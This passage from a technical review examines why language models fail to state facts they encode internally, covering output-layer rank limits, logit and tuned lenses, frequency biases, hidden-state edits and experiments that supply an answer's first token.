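Their multiple-choice results are more relevant to the difference between h(q) and h(q, a). When models had to produce an answer, nearly all did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 recalled 74 percent of its encoded facts on reverse questions. When the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Putting the right answer in the prompt removes the disadvantage, and the candidate answer may help Gekhman and colleagues' probe in the same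 way.

Rare facts show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent from the least visited pages and 84.6 percent from the most visited.

Thinking helped most with facts already encoded. In models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had encoded but not recalled directly, and at most about 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking helps a model find stored facts. They suggest that hidden knowledge in general may consist of facts that the right prompt could bring out.

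### What a softmax bottleneck would predict

In the 7.2 percent of questions that meet the strict conditions, the right answer was missing from all 1,000 samples as well as from the greedy output. Something other than unargmaxable tokens must have made it so improbable, because sampling can still produce those tokens even though greedy decoding never can.

An answer that needs an unargmaxable token should also fail in every context. Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests contradict this for a large share of frontier models' failures. When GPT-5 writes "Bobby Paterson" in more than half of its eight samples after the article, each token of that answer almost certainly has a probability above one half at its position. If GPT-5 has an ordinary output layer without a bias, no unargmaxable token could have such a high probability, and an answer that needed one could appear this often only through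 luck in the samples or a different spelling. The output layer can therefore express the answers for the roughly 17 percent of encoded facts that GPT-5 missed on direct questions. The short question seems to produce a final hidden state that makes the answer too unlikely.

This argument doesn't cover the reverse questions, because the answer to each is the band's name, which already appears in the article, and the encoding tasks don't require the model to produce it. But when the model recovers one of those answers by thinking, it writes the answer through the same output layer.

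P(True) provides another test. It depends only on the difference between the logits of "A" and "B":

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w(A) − w(B)) · h))

P(True) is a linear probe on the final hidden state, except that Gemma 2's soft cap makes the logits slightly nonlinear. The probe's weights come from the unembedding matrix instead of from labeled examples. P(True) was the best external score in all of Gekhman and colleagues' tests, whereas it should be useless if the output layer destroyed evidence about correctness.

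The trained probe's remaining advantage isn't evidence that the output layer keeps the model from stating answers, either. The probe had 2,000 training questions on the same four relations, could use whichever layer worked best, and didn't have to give its result as one of two letters. A fairer comparison would use a version of P(True) with the same training.

P(True) can't rule out every difficulty with generation, though, because it only requires the model to choose between two letters. Even a very narrow output layer can do that, but ranking the right name above tens of thousands of other tokens is harder.

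If the low rank of the output layer caused the gap, models with more tokens per dimension (V/D) should have larger gaps. The next table compares V/D with two measures of the gap, for only three models. Gekhman and colleagues did not make this comparison. V and D come from the models' published configuration files.

| Model | V | D | V/D | Gap in K | Probe with gold answer minus greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
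| Mistral-7B | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 | 48% | 15.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 31 | 14% | 12.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 256,000 | 3,584 | 71 | 57% | 4.9 points |

Neither measure follows the predicted order. Mistral has the smallest ratio by far, but its gap in K is more than three times Llama's. The difference between the probe and greedy decoding exactly reverses the predicted order and is largest for Mistral. Qwen3-32B, which has a ratio of about 30 and a gap in K of 12.5 percent, resembles Llama.

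The comparison is weak evidence. Three models will fall into any given order one time in six by chance, and these three differ in their training data and methods as well as in their output layers. V/D could still have a small effect that the other differences hide, but the table makes it unlikely that V/D is the main reason some models have larger gaps than others.

Calderon and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 allow a comparison within one model family. The vocabulary stays at about 262,000 tokens while D grows from 1,152 in the smallest model to 5,376 in the largest, so V/D falls from about 228 to 49. Encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 percent of the facts as the models grew. Recall failures increased with scale and peaked at 40 percent without thinking. At first this increase is almost unavoidable, because a model must encode a fact before it can fail to recall it in this sense. Still,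 recall failures persisted at the much lower ratio.

The encoding tests don't rule out a subtler form of the explanation. After a short question, several related answers may compete, and the output layer may be unable to give each its proper probability, as happened with Paris, Italy, Rome and France. A long passage can remove this conflict by making one answer dominate, so a model could succeed in the encoding tests and still have the problem after a short question.

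This version has difficulty explaining why some right answers get such low probabilities. If a token is correct one time in ten after a certain kind of prompt, giving it a probability of one in a billion instead of 0.1 would add about 1.8 to the average loss on those prompts. That penalty is so large that a model with limited rank should make many smaller errors first. This argument is weaker for obscure facts, which appear so rarely in training that even a large error adds almost nothing to the total loss.

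Gekhman and colleagues suggest a different cause for the gap. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may concentrate probability on a single answer and leave other plausible ones with almost none, even though the hidden states still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It may also favor fluent answers over accurate ones. Post-training normally doesn't change V or D, so the rank limit stays the same. If the gap were much larger after post-training, the rank limit alone could not explain the increase.

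## Measurements and edits at the final readout

A model computes the first token of its answer from the final hidden state at the end of the question. Gekhman and colleagues' probe doesn't read this state. Ruscio and Thompson call the step from this state to the logits the final readout. Researchers can use the logits to measure how far the correct first token falls below the top-ranked one, and they can edit the state to see what change would have ranked the correct token first.

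### What a logit is made of

Write ‖w(v)‖ for the length of a token's unembedding vector, and u(v) for the vector of length 1 that points the same way. The logit is then a product of two factors:

z(v) = (u(v) · h) × ‖w(v)‖

The first factor, also called the token's support, is the projection of the final hidden state onto the token's direction. It changes with the prompt, while the length is fixed after training.

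In the invented city model, with h = (2, 1, 1), "New" has a support of 2.43 and a vector of length 1.97, while "Chicago" has a support of 2.36 and a vector of length 2.12. The state is closer in direction to "New", but "Chicago" has the higher logit, 5.0 compared with 4.8, because its vector is longer.

In real models, the length of a token's vector depends partly on how often the token occurs. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots this relationship for OLMo-1B, an open model, early in its training. Length rises with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls for the most common tokens.

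Token directions also overlap. The cosine similarity between "New" and "Chicago" is 0.93, much higher than for most pairs of tokens in a real model.

### A built-in preference for common words

Unembedding vectors also vary along a common direction according to how frequent each token is. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that the offset in the final normalization of GPT-2 and BERT points along this direction. The offset therefore shifts every prediction toward common words just before the output layer.

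Newer models usually have no such offset, but they have the direction. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a vector d whose logits match the log of each token's frequency in a large text collection. They found one in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Any final hidden state is then λd plus a remainder perpendicular to d, and the probabilities become

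p(v) ∝ f(v)^λ × L(v)

where f(v) is the token's frequency and L(v) comes from the remainder. A token ten times as common as another gets a tenfold head start at λ = 1, a twofold one at λ = 0.3 and none at λ = 0. Liu and colleagues found that λ falls as a passage supplies more context, jumps back up when the text switches to an unrelated article, and stays high if they shuffle the words. In Llama-3.1-70B it even drops slightly below zero after enough context, which favors rarer tokens.

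This preference can lead a model to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solve 1,536 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, and multiplied λ by 0.65 at every token. This reduced errors by 14.3 percent, or about 27 problems. In one problem about sharing cookies at a birthday party, the unmodified model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and left the host out of the count. The word "invited", which leads to the right count, had a probability of 16 percent, but two tokens that are more common ranked above it. Reducing λ made "invited" the top-ranked token, and the model then counted everyone. The effect is small, though, and only two of the nine models tested improved by a statistically significant amount, even at the best setting for each.

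Some models also have individual neurons (single units of a feed-forward block) that adjust this preference. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "token frequency neurons" in the last layer, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the token's log frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens, which brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

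Entropy neurons make a model less confident by writing to dimensions of the final hidden state that have almost no effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions are like this. Writing to them makes the vector longer, and the final normalization then shrinks the whole vector back to its usual length, including the part that does affect the logits. This reduces the differences between logits but hardly changes their order. Entropy neurons can therefore lower the probability of a right answer considerably without making greedy decoding choose a different token.

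### Reading a middle layer through the output layer

A researcher can also apply the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to a state from an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. This is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Since every block adds its output to the state, the lens shows what the model would predict if the remaining blocks added nothing.

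The remaining blocks do add something, and part of it may be the same for every prompt. Suppose, ignoring normalization for simplicity, that a middle layer of the city model holds (1, 2, 1) and that the later layers add (1, −1, 0) whatever the question is. The final state is then (2, 1, 1), from which the model writes "Chicago". Because the later layers always add the same vector, (1, 2, 1) is this model's way of encoding "Chicago" at the middle layer. The logit lens, however, gives "New" 4.3 and "Chicago" 3.5 there, which makes it look as though the model found the right answer and then suppressed it.

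Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* by comparing the logit lens's average prediction over many positions with the model's average output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the one the model had last read.

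Their tuned lens corrects the state h before decoding it. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a vector b, then applies the normalization and the unembedding matrix to Ah + b. Training fits A and b so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible, without using the correct answers, so the lens has no direct way to learn facts the model lacks. In the example above, it would learn b = (1, −1, 0) and already show "Chicago" at the middle layer.

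That correction could hide the suppression of right answers. If the later layers systematically suppressed them, the tuned lens would learn to predict the result and show the wrong answer at earlier layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly argues that the learned maps may hide intermediate steps because their purpose is to predict the output. Neither lens by itself shows that the model uses what the lens finds.

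### Right first tokens that models do not select

Ruscio and Thompson applied both approaches to wrong answers. They tested eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA, a set of short factual questions about subjects such as people, books and places. They later repeated all the tests on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions, and they used another 1,500 to fit the readers, the tools for looking for the answer in the hidden states. They put three worked examples before every question because base models otherwise often begin with filler instead of an answer.

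The revised version of the paper corrects a serious mistake in the original code, which normalized the final state again after the software had already normalized it. For Qwen2.5-3B, logits computed that way gave the model's real top token in only 16 percent of 50 test cases, compared with 98 percent after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their earlier conclusion that models fall into two types. All results below are from the revised version.

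In this study, a model fails a question if some other token containing a letter or digit outscores the first token of the dataset's first listed answer. Each of the eight models failed 358 to 426 of the 500 questions. The definition is slightly too strict, because a model that starts with "NYC" fails if the listed answer is "New York City". The paper's counts imply that 3 to 7 percent of the failures began with another accepted answer.

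For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson searched for the right answer's first token in the layers between 40 and 90 percent of the network's depth. They used the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens, and a probe trained to tell right first tokens from decoys. The decoys were the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. A right token counts as readable if its best score in these layers is higher than the best score of every decoy. As a control, they trained the same probe with a randomly chosen candidate labeled as right. The table gives the lowest and highest share of failures, across models, in which the right token was readable.

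| Reader | Eight models (%) | Qwen3 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8 | 26.8–33.4 |
| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5 | 33.6–40.7 |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8 | 25.1–27.7 |
| Probe with random labels | 10.0–14.9 | 11.5–13.5 |

The control ranks the right candidate first about as often as chance, which is 11 percent with nine candidates. The trained probe exceeds the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in the eight models, so the hidden states contain some evidence about the right answer in many failures. But the readers often find the right token in different failures, and all three found it in only 10 to 16 percent of failures.

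Readable is also a weaker property than it sounds, because the decoys are other answers of the same type and need not include the token the model actually chose. A middle layer of the city model could score "New" above Paris, Tokyo and six other places and still score "Chicago" above "New". These shares therefore don't measure how often a model scored the right answer highest at some middle layer and then chose another token.

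### Splitting the selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson divide the selection margin, the lead of the right first token a over its strongest competitor b, into a part that is the same for all questions and a part that depends on the question. They average the final hidden states of all the prompts to get h̄, and write each state as h = h̄ + Δh. The margin then splits exactly:

M = (w(a) − w(b)) · h̄ + (w(a) − w(b)) · Δh

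In the city model, w(New) − w(Chicago) is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Suppose the average state is (2, 0.5, 0.5). The baseline margin is then −1 + 0.25 + 0.15 = −0.6. The Empire State Building question contributes Δh = (0, 0.5, 0.5), which adds 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4. The total margin is −0.2, as before. The question moves the state in favor of "New", but not enough to overcome the baseline advantage of "Chicago".

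In the eight models, the baseline favored the competitor in 67 to 82 percent of failures, by 1.1 to 2.0 logits on average over all failures. When the baseline was computed from the average state on ordinary Wikipedia text, the range was 64 to 75 percent. This is partly because the competitor is by definition the highest-scoring alternative, and tokens with a high baseline score highest more often.

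Baseline logits correlate with log frequency at 0.50 to 0.57, so frequency accounts for between a quarter and a third of their variance. To test whether this makes the models miss right answers, Ruscio and Thompson added up the unembedding vectors of all content tokens (those with a letter or digit), weighting each by its log frequency minus the average. They then removed the component of the final state h along the resulting direction r. The dot product r · h is proportional to the covariance between log frequency and the logits, so the edit reduces their correlation to zero.

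This edit put the right token first in only 1.7 to 5.4 percent of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 percent for random edits of the same size. On the Qwen3 models, it did no better than the random edits. It improved the margin, for example by about 1.1 logits more than a random edit in Qwen2.5-3B, but usually not enough to put the right token first.

The mathematics result from Liu and colleagues is compatible with this. There, "invited" already scored almost as high as a comma, one of the most common tokens in English. When a model gets a fact wrong, the alternatives to the right answer are often other names, which may be no more common than the right one. A preference for common words seems to decide some cases where the scores are close, but it explains few of the factual errors in these models.

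### Raising the answer's support

How much more support would the right token have needed? Ruscio and Thompson collected the questions on which each model succeeded and took the median support of the right first token, T. For every failure they then raised the right token's support to that level:

h′ = h + (T − u(a) · h) u(a)

The right token's logit becomes T‖w(a)‖. The competitor's logit changes too, because the two directions overlap. Its remaining lead after the edit, called the excess, is

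e = z(b) + (T − u(a) · h)(u(a) · w(b)) − T‖w(a)‖

For example, suppose that w(a) has length 1 and that the right token has a support of 10, so its logit is also 10. The competitor's logit is 13, the target T is 16, and u(a) · w(b) is 0.3. The edit raises the right token to 16 and the competitor to 13 + 6 × 0.3 = 14.8. The excess is −1.2, so the right token overtakes the competitor. If the competitor had started at 15, it would have reached 16.8 and stayed ahead by 0.8.

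In the city model, each unit of extra support for "New" adds 1.972 to the logit for "New" but 1.977 to the logit for "Chicago". Because of this overlap, the edit could never put "New" first, no matter how high the target was set.

The next table gives the results for all 13 models. For the last two columns, each model generated an answer after a single edit at the first token, with tokens that contain no letter or digit blocked at that step.

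| Model | Failures | Positive excess (%) | Right first token (%) | Right full answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 358 | 15.1 | 84.6 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 423 | 16.1 | 82.7 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 383 | 16.4 | 82.8 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 399 | 7.3 | 92.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 409 | 9.0 | 90.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 426 | 9.2 | 89.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 403 | 9.7 | 89.8 | 33.0 |
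| Mistral-7B | 369 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 434 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 411 | 42.8 | 56.2 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 401 | 24.4 | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 388 | 26.3 | 72.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 377 | 14.3 | 85.4 | 37.1 |

In the eight original models, the edit put the right token first in 82.7 to 92.5 percent of failures. Random edits of the same size did so in less than 1 percent when Ruscio and Thompson computed the logits without generating text. Lowering the competitor's support to the level typical of successes, without raising the answer's, recovered only 2.6 to 7.6 percent. The excess predicted the outcome almost perfectly. No failure with a positive excess recovered, and at most ten failures per model without one stayed wrong, because a third token won or there was a tie. This accuracy follows from algebra, so it doesn't test what caused the error.

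These results are strong evidence that the output layer can express the answers. For most failures, there is a state from which the right token outranks every other content token, so its vector can't lie inside the convex hull of theirs. The edited state usually has a length that the final normalization wouldn't produce, but these models have no bias in the output layer, so the length doesn't affect the ranking. The failures that the edit didn't repair aren't evidence of unargmaxable tokens, because recovery in the eight models rose to between 94 and 98 percent when the target was the upper quartile of successes instead of the median.

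Across the five Qwen3 models, which all have vocabularies of about 152,000 tokens, the share of failures with a positive excess falls from 51 to 14 percent as the width D grows from 1,024 to 5,120. This trend could reflect the output layer's low rank, but width and vocabulary size can't explain all the variation between models. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B both have a width of 2,048 and the same vocabulary size, according to their configuration files, yet their shares are 9 and 43 percent.

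The edit doesn't show that a model represented the answer, because Ruscio and Thompson had to specify which token to raise. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a is true, so raising "Boston" to the same level of support could make the model write "Boston". The target also comes from questions on which the correct token ranked first, so a high recovery rate is roughly what one should expect. With the target at the lower quartile, recovery in Llama-3.2-1B falls from 83 to 32 percent.

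Ruscio and Thompson used the logit lens to identify failures where the right token was readable in the middle layers, then matched them with unreadable failures that had similar margins. The readable failures recovered less often in all 13 models, by 7 to 16 points in the eight original models and 8 to 31 points in the Qwen3 models, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in every model. If the edit released knowledge that a model was holding back, the readable failures should have recovered more often. Ruscio and Thompson describe the older matched comparisons as provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up some records, but the Qwen3 runs avoid that problem.

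So the right token lacked support, but the edit can't show why. The model may never have learned the fact, it may have failed to retrieve it from a short question, or later layers may have weakened evidence present in an earlier layer.

### Most recovered first tokens lead to wrong answers

After the edit, the eight models gave the right full answer in only 30.5 to 38.0 percent of failures. Blocking the non-content tokens contributes little to this. On the Qwen3 models, where Ruscio and Thompson tested blocking alone, it produced the right full answer in 1.5 to 5.0 percent of failures.

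One reason for the gap is that different answers can share a first token, so a model that has written "John" still has to choose among many authors. The edit changes only one state, and the model computes the later tokens from new, unedited states. A model that had the whole answer available and only failed to start it should usually have finished it correctly, so the low rate suggests that in many failures the model lacked more than support for one token.

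Even the correct full answers may overstate what the models knew, because "York" is easy to guess after "New", whether or not the model connects the Empire State Building with New York. Experiments that supply the first token as text have the same problem.

### One fact, two wordings

Facts that a model gets right in one prompt and wrong in another are better evidence about what models know. Ruscio and Thompson put each question in four formats, for example with "Question" and "Answer" or with "Q" and "A" as labels. They looked for questions where one format produced the right answer and another failed at the first token. They then copied hidden states from the successful run into the failing one and ran the rest of the network.

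Replacing the state that enters the last quarter of the layers with the one from a successful run on the same fact put the right token first in 56 to 89 percent of the failing runs. States from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12 percent, so the copied state carries information specific to the fact. The Qwen3 models gave similar results, with 67 to 90 percent for the same fact and at most 23 percent for a different one.

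Copying only the outputs of the late feed-forward blocks also worked in 50 to 90 percent of cases, compared to at most 10 percent with a different fact. The late attention blocks had a less consistent effect, which was significant in two of the eight models. Copying a band of middle layers recovered 39 to 74 percent, so the support doesn't arise only at the end of the network.

In these cases the model has the fact and its output layer can start the answer, but one format produces a state with too little support for that answer. Such cases seem to be uncommon. In the eight original models, a search of all 500 questions found only 18 to 45 such pairs per model, so at most 4 to 13 percent of each model's failures became successes in another format. However, the formats barely changed the wording of the questions, and the longer contexts used by Calderon and colleagues recovered many more facts.

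Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the evidence found with the logit lens influences the output. They removed the correct token's direction from the middle-layer state at the layer where it was most readable. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. Some fall is almost unavoidable, because later blocks add to the state and a middle layer's contribution carries through to the end. The result shows that the later layers don't fully make up for the loss.

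### Do late layers suppress right answers?

Several recent papers report that correct answers appear in the middle of the network and disappear near the end. Even if this is true, the answers are lost before the output layer.

*CoRect* (2026) studies conflicts between what a prompt says and what a model learned in training. In one example, the logit lens showed the middle layers strongly favoring the right answer, 111, but the model wrote 5. The paper reports that the right answer was present internally in over 56 percent of the errors. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested models on counting characters. Probes could read the right count from the hidden states, but the logit lens showed the later layers suppressing it. The last feed-forward block caused most of this suppression, lowering the right answer's probability by about 7.5 percent.

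Both papers measure the decline with the logit lens, which can show the same decline when the later layers add one fixed vector to every state. A lower probability for the right answer may also be hedging. Stolfo and colleagues found that an entropy neuron in GPT-2 slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. A late block that does this lowers the probability of many right answers without changing which token ranks first.

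*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) avoids the first problem by using the tuned lens. The paper tests models such as Qwen 3.5 9B on sequences from an artificial random process whose correct next-token probabilities are known. The lens's predictions were closest to those probabilities at early to middle layers and moved away from them in later layers. The lens learns only from the model's own outputs, so it couldn't have learned the correct probabilities separately. The paper's suggested explanation is that patterns learned from ordinary text dominate in the later layers. This is good evidence that late layers can make a prediction worse, but the change was small and the task was very different from factual recall.

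A more direct test is to replace a block's output and run the rest of the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) initially conjectured that feed-forward blocks in layers 28 to 35 suppress one of two possible answers, but rejected this after replacing their outputs showed that they mainly promote an answer.

Late changes can also be useful. *DoLa* (2023) found that LLaMA-7B was still changing its predictions of factual tokens in its last layers, and took this as a sign that those layers add knowledge. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers. The models first promoted all the right answers, and the late layers then suppressed those already given so that the model wouldn't repeat itself. Anyone tracking only a suppressed answer would see a right answer lose support, although the model was working properly.

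For ordinary factual errors, the wrong answer usually seems to form well before the final layer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) followed the hidden states of four models as they answered short factual questions. The states carried only a weak trace of the answer for the first half to two thirds of the layers. Then the answer, right or wrong, appeared at a single layer. In near misses, the right answer already ranked second at that layer. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that wrong answers tend to settle slightly later than right ones, but the correlation was mostly below 0.3.

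*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that answers questions about sound recordings. The model had formed 58.9 percent of its wrong answers within the first fifth of its layers and 84.9 percent before the output layer. Usually, the wrong answer appeared at about the depth where right answers first appear, and later layers did not change it.

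## Experiments that supply or vary the first token of an answer

Ruscio and Thompson changed the final hidden state so that the right first token would get the highest probability. A simpler test of the same step puts the right first token at the start of the model's reply and lets the model write the rest, which requires no access to hidden states.

The first token largely determines which answer a model gives, while later tokens mostly complete it. For example, suppose a model asked "Who wrote *Things Fall Apart*?" splits the right answer, "Chinua Achebe", into "Ch", "inua" and "Achebe". It gives "Ch" a probability of 0.04, the next two tokens 0.99 each and the end marker 0.97. The complete answer then has a probability of only 0.038, but once "Ch" is in place, the remaining tokens together have a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding still doesn't produce this answer, because "W", the start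 of "Wole Soyinka", has a probability of 0.30 and is chosen over "Ch".

But the rest of Achebe's name may be easy to predict after "Ch", as "York" is after "New", so a near-certain continuation doesn't show that the model represents the author.

### Uncertainty is highest where the answer starts

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

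The entropy of a next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and log k when k tokens share it equally. Sok and colleagues computed it at each position of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the trivia questions in TriviaQA. Entropy was highest at the first token and fell sharply afterwards. Any model that can spell names would show this fall, because the first token of a name makes the rest easier to predict. The more informative result is that the first token's entropy alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer, while the entropies of the second and third tokens did much worse.

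AUROC measures how well first-token entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 16 models and three sets of English questions, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.83.

Longer texts show a similar pattern. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examined responses from four older Llama 2 and Mistral models in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages. Entropy distinguished the first token of an unsupported passage from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens in the same passage the AUROC was only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. Once these models have begun an error, they seem to continue it about as confidently as a true statement.

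When a model replies in full sentences, the answer may begin several words in. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, collected 500 such replies from Qwen3.5-9B. Averaged across replies, entropy was highest at the answer's first token, but that token had the highest entropy in only 20 percent of individual replies, so entropy alone is a poor guide to where the answer begins.

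All of this shows where a model is uncertain. It doesn't show that a different first token would have led to the right answer.

### What happens when the right token is supplied

Sok and colleagues tested that directly on 16 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Their prompt gave five worked examples and asked for only the answer. They split the dataset's listed answer (the gold answer) into tokens with each model's own tokenizer, placed the first token at the start of the reply as a "cue", and had the model generate the rest with greedy decoding. Another language model graded the replies against the gold answer and its accepted variants.

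When the gold answer is a single token, the cue is the whole answer, so the main results leave out these questions, about a tenth of the English ones. The table covers seven of the models on the remaining questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions. NQ-Open and WebQuestions contain questions that people typed into Google.

| Model | Wrong without the cue (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
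|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 93.8 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 33.3 | 44.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 66.6 | 44.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 37.8 | 46.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 25.0 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 85.0 | 31.9 | 19.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 32.3 | 44.5 | 4.8 |

The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors across the 16 models, and between 40 and 50 percent in all but the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them. Most of these rates are somewhat higher than the roughly one third of full answers that Ruscio and Thompson's edit recovered on different questions in their eight original models.

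The cue also made some right answers wrong, probably in part because the model would otherwise have used a different accepted wording. For every model, the cue corrected more than three times as many answers as it made wrong.

Sok and colleagues tested whether longer cues would help much more by finding the shortest part of the gold answer that corrected each error. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer cues combined. Even the complete gold answer left some errors uncorrected, including 15 to 19 percent of those made by the largest model of each family. A model can still make an error by adding to the answer, as when Llama-3.1-8B was given "Colorado" and continued to "Colorado River". Grading mistakes may account for other errors. One of the researchers checked 200 graded responses and found that the grading model had made 14 mistakes, in 13 of which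 it had rejected a correct answer.

The cue also raised accuracy for every model in all seven languages of MKQA, a multilingual question set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain ranged from 15.7 percentage points in Russian to 26.7 in Spanish. Gains were generally smaller in non-Latin scripts, where a first token tends to cover less of the answer.

The effect depends on how highly the model had already ranked the token. These figures are averages over the 16 models.

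| Rank of the gold first token | Corrected by the cue (%) | Share of all errors (%) | Estimated share of all corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 2–5 | 65.5 | 21.6 | 32 |
| 6–50 | 50.7 | 30.0 | 34 |
| 51–1,000 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 23 |
| Below 1,000 | 30.3 | 13.6 | 9 |

The last column, the product of the other two, shows that roughly a third of the corrected errors had the right token in second to fifth place. The output layer had already scored these tokens well above almost the whole vocabulary, so it probably could express them. But another third had the right token below fiftieth place, where a decoding rule would rarely try it.

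### Does the cue give the answer away?

Supplying the first token can help a model guess an answer it doesn't know, just as someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". Sok and colleagues raise this objection, and their table shows how serious it is. Supplying a token of probability p conveys −log₂ p bits. A second-ranked token with a probability of 0.25 therefore conveys 2 bits. A token ranked below the thousandth place must have a probability under 1/1,000, so it conveys about 10 bits or more, enough to single out one of 1,000 equally likely answers. Excluding errors where the model had already chosen the gold token, the cue corrects the smallest share of errors where it conveys the most information, which suggests that information about the answer isn't enough by itself to correct an error. But the corrections in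 that group are also the weakest evidence that the model knew the answer.

Three of the controls used other words as cues. One, a random token, lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average. Another, the phrase "Given the question, my answer is:", changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by less than one point on each question set. These two results show that adding opening text does not by itself improve accuracy.

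The third control supplied the model's most probable first token other than the gold one, and accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the drop comes only from questions where the model would have started with the gold token and the control replaced it. On the other questions, the control supplied the token the model would have written anyway. None of the three controls tests whether the gold token helps by revealing the answer.

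In a more useful comparison, Sok and colleagues took as candidates the smallest set of first tokens that together held 95 percent of the model's probability for each question, and completed each one greedily. They counted a question as solvable if any completion was right. They split the errors by whether any of the candidates could begin the gold answer.

| Model | Gold start among candidates? | Errors | Corrected by the cue (%) | Solvable from candidates (%) |
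|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | yes | 2,004 | 54.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | no | 2,624 | 40.4 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | yes | 1,265 | 49.6 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | no | 1,793 | 44.6 | 22.6 |

In about half of the errors that the cue corrected in the 8B model, the right start was already among the candidates, so the cue only selected among starts that the model gave a high probability. In many of these cases the cue supplied few bits of information, which makes it a less convincing explanation that the cue gave the answer away. In the other half, the cue supplied a start that the model had given a very low probability.

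If the cue simply gave answers away, we would expect it to help most when its first token begins only one answer in the dataset. Sok and colleagues checked this on all questions where no candidate could begin the gold answer, including those the model got right without help. Accuracy with the cue was about 8 points higher than with the best candidate when the token was unique to one answer, and 10 to 16 points higher when 2 to 20 answers shared it. The advantage almost vanished when 21 or more did. This is weak evidence that the cue doesn't simply give answers away, because a token shared by many answers in the dataset can still reveal the answer to a particular question. For example, many answers may start with "P" when only one of them is a plausible Olympic city.

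### Sampled reasoning reaches many of the same answers

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering mainly recovers facts a model has encoded. Sok and colleagues therefore had the two Llama models answer each question 16 times with step-by-step reasoning and no cue, and counted an error as recovered if any of the 16 answers was right. In the 8B model, reasoning recovered 77 percent of the errors that the cue had corrected and 59 percent of all errors. In the 70B model, it recovered 62 and 47 percent.

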